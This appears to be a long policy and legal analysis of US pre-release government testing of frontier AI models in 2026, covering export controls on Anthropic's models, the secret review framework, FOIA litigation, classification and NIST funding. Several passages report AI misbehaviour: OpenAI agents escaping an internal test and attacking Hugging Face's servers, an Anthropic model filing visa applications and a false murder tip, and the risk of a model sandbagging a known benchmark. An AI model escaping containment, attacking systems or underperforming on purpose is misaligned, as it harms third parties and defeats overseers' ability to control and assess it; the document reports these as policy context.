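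According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

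Both are a poor fit. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter's licence requirement covered every foreign person, including Canadians. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

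The department's best answer may be that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument. The export rules do not restrict showing a foreigner in the United States the compiled form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If showing the compiled program does not count as releasing its source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should count as releasing the model just because it could be distilled.

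The dispute ended before any court settled the point. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The lawsuit may have had little to do with the controls being lifted, but once they were gone, a court might find nothing left to decide. In July S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, had told a House committee that no other agency reviewed the decision or was required to.

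In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power to support the testing. The company described these promises as partly a continuation of what it already did. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June easing the controls mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic made the new promises while negotiating to get its products back on sale, so they were not voluntary in the ordinary sense.

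### The argument that the review is a licence in practice

A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* on 26 June 2026 that the order had set up "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Later that summer the Center for American Progress, usually on the other side of politics, came to the same view. It argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though it conceded that no single step did.

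The order lets the government use a secret standard to designate which models need review. Under its text, a designation has no legal effect, and the developer chooses whether to ask for one. But in June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, so it evidently did not need a designation to do so.

Critics point to the Anthropic letter as proof that the government can take a model off the market. One reply is that the letter was an emergency measure, aimed at a particular reported danger in a model already on sale. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It was not a punishment for refusing to be tested, because Anthropic had invited the US government to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. The episode weakens the claim that the administration punishes companies that stay out of testing, but it supports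 the broader claim that a developer needs the government's consent to keep selling a model. The letter's legal weaknesses do not help a developer much, because it has to obey first and litigate later, and 18 days is a long time to have a leading model off the market.

The argument also depends on other developers having started to seek approval. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited launch, which it called a short-term step. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light". OpenAI agreed to the request, and the delay was short. But it agreed two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, and Altman began his announcement with "Bad news", which suggests that the limited launch was not his preference.

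Officials have also spoken of approving models. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was under a licence requirement at the time, so he used the word correctly, but his wording is weak evidence that models without such a requirement need approval.

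A more serious objection to calling the review a licensing system is that it has no criteria, applications or formal refusals. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model released, and Axios called the situation "ad hoc". The review may therefore not count as a licence, but a developer would probably prefer a real one, because it could read the criteria and appeal.

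On balance, the critics have a good case for June and July 2026, when two leading developers held back models because officials wanted them to. There is less evidence about what came later, and some of it comes from a dispute over Britain.

### The request to keep models from British testers

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

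If that is accurate, by September the US government routinely expected to review models before anyone else did. Section 3 does not mention foreign governments, and officials do not seem to have cited any law, so this looks like informal pressure. Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. When it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, it said the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was coordinating with the government to widen access. It declined to tell Politico whether the request was the reason. In June, by contrast, the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

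The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal came within three weeks of the request becoming public, apparently without any formal procedure, and officials could bring the request back just as easily.

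The case is less informative about how developers would respond to a costly request. Anthropic gave up some useful outside testing by waiting, but it did not have to delay a sale. A company might agree to that kind of wait and still refuse to hold back a finished product for a month.

### A developer that declines

The order imposes no consequences on a developer that tells the NSA it will not take part. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' compliance. The government's options under other laws depend heavily on how the developer distributes its model.

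A company that sells online access to customers worldwide is the most exposed. The Commerce Department could send such a company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. In principle the company could keep serving Americans, but Anthropic's experience suggests it would have to cut off all its customers until it could verify their nationality.

A developer that publishes its model's weights faces less risk of government action afterward. The export rules exempt software that has already been widely disseminated, and nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers. The government would have to act before publication, when it might not know what the model could do because the developer had declined the test.

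A developer with large federal contracts might agree to testing for fear of losing them, even if nobody had threatened it. That fear could come from seeing the Defense Department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. The Center for American Progress links the department's dispute with the company to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms for using its models on classified systems.

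A developer of open-weight models that sells nothing to the government can therefore refuse most easily. This is a security problem because open weights are the hardest to control after release.

### The White House accord

Unlike the June order, the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September concerns how the companies supervise themselves. It provides for internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight, the "four layers of controls and auditing" quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

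Trump called the accord "morally binding", which fairly describes its legal status. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

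Ten days later, after two incidents involving Anthropic models, the Super Intelligence Force said all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and repair the harm. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, and police in Philadelphia had received a false murder tip from an Anthropic model. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", the Force said in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). It also referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, presumably the accord, and told them to honour their obligations, but it named no statute or penalty.

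A press statement cannot create a legal duty to report. But a company that publicly promises controls and then fails to keep them may face action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive business practices. The commission has acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary privacy framework. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a co-chair of the Force. It is unclear whether the accord is specific enough to support such a case.

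*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Clayton would know the model from Wall Street, where most stockbrokers must by law belong to a self-regulatory body that can fine or expel them. Without a similar law, an AI developer could leave the organisation. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

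### What could make testing compulsory

The law people most often mention is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies put national defence orders ahead of their other work, and lets the government demand information about the industries that defence depends on. Biden's 2023 order used the second power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not make them hand over the models, and Trump rescinded it before the Commerce Department completed a detailed reporting rule.

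A president could try to go further and place a priority order for access to an unreleased model, arguing that testing it is a service the national defence needs. The developer would probably object that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and no court has ruled on such a use. Even if the government won, it would get access to the model but no clear power to delay its release. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

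Export controls can hold up foreign access, and the Commerce Department could require a test before granting a licence. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly version of what happened in June, in which the department would publish technical thresholds under a temporary export classification that applied to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models needed a licence, but it would still be unclear whether remote access counts as an export.

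The president's emergency economic powers, which support most US sanctions, cover a wider range of dealings with foreigners. But they exempt "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a model and its answers arguably fall within that exemption, and this route is even shakier than export controls.

None of these laws plainly allows the government to require a test before a model goes on sale to Americans, so the government would probably need a new statute to do that. The Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance. Developers would also argue that a ban on release restricts speech.

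The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is probably the bill that goes furthest towards compulsory testing. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department, forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, though it mainly addresses discrimination. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers security testing of frontier models.

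The Center for American Progress also names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problem. It wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily if the government discloses the decision and the developer can challenge it in court. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it lost its models. The company wrote that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

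## Who may see the models and the test results

An open process for blocking a release, such as Anthropic asked for, would require disclosing evidence that developers and the government both have reasons to keep secret. A developer wants to keep its weights, training methods and unreleased products from competitors. The government wants to keep its classified benchmark, and what it knows about foreign hackers and weapons, from anyone without a clearance.

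The law protects a developer's own material fairly well, but it is much less clear about test findings, which are harder to classify because they come from both the government's questions and the company's model. A developer may want to withhold a finding because it is embarrassing, and officials may want to withhold it because it would help an attacker.

### A developer's material in federal hands

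The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who does so faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job. A NIST tester who sold a description of an unreleased model to a rival would clearly break this law. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, although a company that learns of a planned disclosure in time can ask a court to review the agency's decision. The Act also covers few contractors, so an agency that hires an outside laboratory has to require it by contract to keep the information confidential.

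The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. For decades, courts often asked whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

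A developer's weights and safeguard designs easily meet that standard, but test findings may not. If a NIST evaluator tries 50 attacks and records that 40 worked, the government has produced that record rather than obtaining it from the company. The agency could probably black out a description of the classifier that the attacks got past, because the developer supplied it, but would have more trouble using exemption 4 to withhold the success rate. Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure to withhold a record, unless another law forbids disclosure. Courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts under this exemption.

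The legal form of the testing agreement affects how well the results are protected from disclosure. The statute on CRADAs forbids a federal laboratory from disclosing confidential business information it gets from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect the results of their joint work for up to five years, if those results would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. Under a CRADA, the 40 successes out of 50 could therefore stay secret until the model was long obsolete. A memorandum of understanding does not automatically provide that protection. The center has a CRADA with OpenMined for research on confidential testing, but only memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, so findings about the most capable models may have weaker protection than that research.

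Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to handle a model steals or leaks it. The order leaves the agencies to write the actual requirements, such as how many people may use a model or when the government must delete its copy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to contain these requirements. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, a developer would need a separate binding agreement to hold the agencies to them.

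### Sharing and use within the government

These laws do little to stop one agency from passing a developer's secrets to another. FOIA concerns release to the public, and agencies generally read the Trade Secrets Act as allowing them to share information for official purposes. The TRAINS Taskforce depends on such sharing, since a chemist at one agency may notice something that a cybersecurity specialist at another would miss. But sharing also puts the material on more networks that hackers could break into.

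A developer may worry more about what officials do with a finding than about who reads it. NIST and the bureau that runs export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. In June the department acted against Fable 5 based on a report by Amazon researchers, and no published rule would stop it from acting on a report by NIST's testers. The Federal Trade Commission might also want to see a finding that a company's safeguards fail, if the company had advertised them as robust. The word "use" in the order's list could refer to limits on such uses of findings, but the public cannot check.

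Congress addressed a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about hacking threats and software flaws. The Act exempts what they share from FOIA and largely bars agencies from using that information to regulate a company's lawful activities. A developer that reported a flaw in its product under the Act might get that protection, but a finding about a model's knowledge of toxins probably would not qualify, because the Act concerns threats to computer systems. The Act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and when Protect Democracy filed its *Complaint* (2026) in September 2026, the Act was due to expire again at the end of the month.

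Extending such a limit to all test findings would make developers more willing to show officials their worst results. But if testers found a model dangerous and the developer refused to fix it, they would be unable to give the evidence to the agency with power to act. A sensible compromise might protect only developers that repair a flaw within a set time.

### Classified benchmarks and results

Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see classified material. At least part of the benchmark should be classified, because a published list of tasks would show attackers what the government worries about, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But developers then have to ask the government whether their models reach the threshold, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing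 AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted. Findings may also be hard to use, because clearances often take months and the engineer who could repair a safeguard may not have one.

Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot classify everything its testers see. A developer's staff could normally go on discussing a weakness they had found themselves, even if government testers later found it too. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even when a private person creates it. No court seems to have decided how the Act applies to something a model writes.

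A model being tested at the NSA might also discover an unknown flaw in another company's product, such as a popular web browser. The browser's maker would want to know at once, but the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017. Several agencies weigh the flaw's value to intelligence against the danger of leaving it unfixed. If the model is about to go on sale, its customers may soon find the same flaw, so the case for secrecy is weaker than usual.

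### The case for disclosure

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued over the framework, wants the government to disclose the programme's rules, including who takes part and how officials choose trusted partners. It is not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold. It argues that without the rules, Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review it, and a company left off the list of partners cannot find out why. Publishing the rules would not help an attacker break into anything, so this is the easiest part of the case for disclosure to accept.

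The group also argues that secrecy hampers safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that some 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure. The episode shows that a developer can publish a great deal within weeks, but it is less useful as a guide to handling findings from before a release, when the weakness may still be unfixed.

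Some members of Congress want more openness for commercial reasons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, told the White House that open findings help the whole research community, and that the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let the center publish, but only "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In August, a group of senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models could make Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

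ABC News compared AI with cars, noting that government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The comparison is limited because a driver who learns that a car has weak doors can buy another, and few people could use the information to hurt anyone, while a working jailbreak helps attackers as soon as it is published. That is a reason to leave out the method or delay publishing it until the flaw is fixed, but it does not justify hiding that a test took place or how the model did overall.

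The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the government's evaluation standards inside the classified system, and the agencies would keep the final decision. The federation concedes that this would take time and money, but thinks it manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and defence contracts. Their review would catch some mistakes without revealing the benchmark, though the public would still have to trust assessors whose work it could not read.

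### The lawsuit over the framework

On 3 August, a White House official explained the decision not to publish the framework by telling reporters that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, staff went over the finished framework with invited companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios. It was still unpublished more than a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

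Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. It asked the judge to order the agencies to produce the records by the end of September, with an index justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026). The White House science office released a first batch of 132 pages in mid-September. Screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that the office had blacked out almost everything except some officials' names.

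The nonprofit then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a 24 May draft of the June order, which the government identified as its document on the legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before release.

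These messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. This supports the critics who saw something like a licensing system that summer. The messages do not show whether officials ever refused a partner that a developer proposed.

The government has a reasonable argument for withholding the partners' names. It told Protect Democracy that the names came from confidential customer lists, and companies usually keep such lists private, so exemption 4 may well apply.

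The government's case for withholding the framework looks weaker. It relies partly on exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, although a government official called the framework unclassified in August. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions, so the two positions may be consistent. But if officials showed the text to company staff without clearances, they will struggle to explain why disclosure could now cause "grave damage to national security". The government also relies on exemption 3, which covers information protected by another statute, and cites the 2015 cybersecurity Act. That Act mainly protects information that companies share with the government, but the government wrote the framework.

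The remaining ground is exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and privileged communications, including some with the president. A finished framework that agencies apply to companies is not much like a deliberation. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had circulated it widely as working policy. But judges usually defer to officials on national security, so Protect Democracy could win on exemption 5 and still lose on exemption 1. The judge could read the seven pages privately before deciding. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

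### The halt in the center's reports

In June 2026, while other agencies were building the classified benchmark, officials including Sean Cairncross told the center to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. Cairncross's office later refused to release the framework. Officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was to go on testing and share its results within the government. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

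The center still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the center's news since June includes assessments of three Chinese models and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, but no report on a test of a particular American model. On 24 November the center asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

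The reports on Chinese models contain some information about American ones. In July the center and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The result shows that the leading American models are capable of dangerous attacks without these safeguards, but customers cannot use it to choose between the models because the report does not name them.

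The halt may have changed less than the headlines suggested. In late 2024 the center, under its first name, and its British counterpart published joint pre-release test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By September 2025 the center was leaving the details to the companies' own posts. The June instruction made this practice a policy and removed the chance that the center would publish a finding against a developer's wishes.

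Security and trade secrets do not easily explain everything the center has held back. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, complained in August that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told the center to study these and publish "as appropriate". Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department for its reasons. Such findings would not help a hacker or reveal anything confidential about an American company.

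### A weakness found ten days before release

Suppose the center's testers find that a short, innocent-looking instruction gets a new model to write working attacks on the control systems of water plants. The developer plans to start selling the model to the public in ten days, and a few trusted partners already have it.

The testers can tell the developer about a weakness at once, as they did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, because it is in the company's own product. If they found it with classified questions, they can give the details only to employees with security clearances. They might then spend two or three of the ten days reproducing it with unclassified questions, so that the right engineers could work on it.

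The testers can also alert the NSA, CISA and the White House to a finding. Those offices could pass it to the export-control bureau, which might send the developer a letter like the one in June. The developer might not know which officials had learned of the finding.

CISA would want to warn the water plants, and it could tell them to check certain equipment without mentioning the model. To name the unreleased model and describe the flaw, it would need the developer's consent or some legal authority. Otherwise, its staff would risk breaching the Trade Secrets Act. The trusted partners would most likely hear from the developer, which has contracts with them, though officials also know who they are. If the British institute was testing the model too, the developer could tell it directly. The center would have to check whether its agreement let it share the finding abroad.

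No general federal law gives ordinary customers a right to know about a flaw before the launch. A FOIA request would be too slow to help them, because an agency has 20 working days to answer and often takes much longer. If the developer repaired the flaw, customers might later find a brief mention of it in the system card. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to describe the role of outside evaluators. But it lets them remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Investors might learn more than customers if the company was preparing to sell shares, because it would have to disclose any risk serious enough to matter to a buyer.

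If the developer released the model without fixing the flaw, the testers could not easily warn the public. Federal whistleblower law does not protect an employee who gives a reporter classified information, or information that a statute specifically forbids employees to disclose. The Trade Secrets Act may well count as such a statute. The employee could more safely go to the department's inspector general or, through the proper channels, to Congress. FOIA's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold records from Congress, so a committee that learned of the flaw could demand the test report and decide how much to make public.

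## What testing costs and who pays now

Reproducing that weakness with unclassified questions would take several days of work by the center's testers, help from the developer's engineers and a lot of computing. Neither NIST nor the developers have published who pays for such work, but each side appears to cover its own costs. The government's share is better documented because Congress has to approve it.

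| Cost | Who appears to pay now | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce center's staff | Taxpayers, through NIST | Budgets, but no headcount for the center alone |
| Testers from other agencies | Taxpayers, through those agencies | Almost nothing |
| Government computing | Taxpayers | Broad categories in NIST's plans |
| Secure facilities | Taxpayers, probably through defence and energy budgets | No figures |
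| The developer's engineers, model usage and special versions | The developer | Descriptions of the work, without prices |
| Outside experts | The government, the developer or donors | A few planned totals at NIST |
| Delay before release | The developer, and customers who wait | No figures |

### The center's budget and staff

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. For fiscal 2026 it gave NIST at least $55 million for AI work, including up to $10 million for the center, according to the agreement quoted by the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have spent less.

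The center also received a $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies improve their technology. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger center, therefore puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives a base of $11 million. The extra million may come from NIST's wider AI program, which got $1 million more than the minimum Congress had set.

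| Fiscal year | The center | NIST's whole AI programme | Full-time staff in that programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $10 million, plus part of the loan | $51 million | 67 |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus part of the loan | $56 million | 82 |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $73 million | 111 |

The staff figures count two half-time employees as one and include people who work on AI elsewhere in NIST. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $11 million would pay for at most about 31 people if the center bought no computing and hired no contractors. NIST plans to pay its new evaluation scientists salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000, less than IFP assumed, so it might be able to hire a few more.

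The planned move of three senior officials to the White House would noticeably affect a group that small, and ABC News reported other departures.

### The money for 2027

The administration wants the center to grow. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would add $16 million to the center's base budget. This is the only program increase in the request, which would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million.

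About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 positions, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. Pay and benefits would account for about a third of the increase, and much of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, equipment, and communications and utilities. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, but it set those targets before officials told the center to pause its public reports.

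In June, NIST gave the request as $28 million instead of $27 million in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The difference is almost exactly the inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme, so Gates and Szakal may have counted that adjustment as the center's.

In Congress, the House Appropriations Committee has so far proposed giving the center $12 million less than the administration requested, though it would give NIST as a whole about $446 million more. The committee approved its spending bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's report on the bill (2026) provides up to $15 million for the center, part of which would have to fund grants for research on the security of AI chips and ways to verify where they are.

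The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular discretionary funding for all the agencies in the bill. It names AI among the fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. The draft is dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the committee still had to vote on it. The House and Senate would then have to agree on a final figure.

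In the meantime, agencies depend on temporary funding, normally at the previous year's rate. In August, Senate appropriators proposed a stopgap that would last until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The center therefore cannot count on the larger budget when it plans tests or hires staff.

A separate bill would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill then had to pass the full House and the Senate. Even if it became law, appropriators would have to provide the money each year and could provide less.

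The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The committee's chairman also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

### What a larger center might cost

According to ABC News, the center's $10 million a year is about one eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The British institute also funds outside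 research, so the gap in testing is probably smaller than the gap in budgets.

IFP's estimates of the center's own needs are more useful. IFP estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year and that one able to do everything in the administration's 2025 AI plan would cost $84 million. The limited center would run its main tests on new American and foreign models but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. IFP based both figures on staffing plans, interviews with people at evaluation organizations, and staffing at similar institutes. They are forecasts by an advocate of more funding, although the administration's request was close to the lower figure.

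In the larger budget, IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to monitoring AI and running the evaluations. A good test takes a lot of work to design, but the center can use it on many models. IFP thinks some tests could go years without major changes. That may be optimistic for hacking tests, because once a model completes every task in a test, the test is no longer useful for comparing stronger models.

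IFP puts computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or nearly $6 million a year in the larger budget. This seems low for an organisation that would test many models continuously, unless developers provided much of the model usage for free.

### The cost of one evaluation

NIST does not publish the cost of an evaluation, but the earlier count of more than 40 completed by May 2026 allows a rough estimate. In the 20 months after the first agreements, the center's allocation would have come to about $17 million, or $27 million with the whole loan. That is between $400,000 and $700,000 per evaluation if the center did nothing else. It also wrote guidance and did research, so its own average cost per evaluation was probably lower. The estimate leaves out whatever developers and other agencies contributed.

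An ordinary benchmark run is much cheaper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper by a team led by Princeton University researchers, reports running AI agents on test tasks 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. A long hacking exercise costs more, because the model may work for hours and the testers have to build a network for it to attack.

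Much of the remaining expense is skilled labour. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn, for instance, whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was flawed. Evaluators also need time to experiment with the tools they give a model, since a poor setup can make a capable model look weak.

Some searches for weaknesses need a lot of computing. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour. Repeating that search on a single model would cost the center a tenth of its annual allocation.

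### The security agencies' share

Because Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies will pay for some of their new tasks. The Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it has to set up.

An agency that takes on a task without new money has to give up other work. If the NSA assigns ten hacking specialists to its AI benchmark, they stop looking for flaws in foreign networks, and the public never sees the expense. The same is true of the chemists and biologists whom other agencies lend to the center through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA's detailed budget is classified, so outsiders cannot estimate what its tests cost. Secure rooms are expensive to build and run, but the agency already has many, so testing a model in one may add little cost.

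### What developers and outside experts contribute

Developers have described their contributions, such as OpenAI's months of repairs with the British testers, but haven't said how much they cost. If an engineer costs a company $700,000 a year, five working full time for six weeks would cost about $400,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but it may miss those engineers in the weeks before a release, when it needs them most.

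Giving government testers a version of a model without refusals may cost developers less than it seems, because they often make one for their own tests anyway. The extra work is keeping that version secure, for instance by limiting who can use it and recording what they do.

When testers use a model, the developer pays to run the computers, which usually costs less than the price it charges customers. But when computing capacity is scarce, a test can take capacity from paying customers, and the price they would have paid is a better measure of the cost.

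Outside experts can test models for the government or for developers. NIST's proposed increase for 2027 includes about $3 million for research contracts and $2.1 million for other services from outside the government, and some of that money could pay for testers. Developers give private groups such as SecureBio access to new models but rarely disclose whether they pay them. OpenMined cannot receive federal funds under its CRADA with the center, so it must fund its part of the research from other sources or through a separate agreement.

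### Federal rules on money and free services

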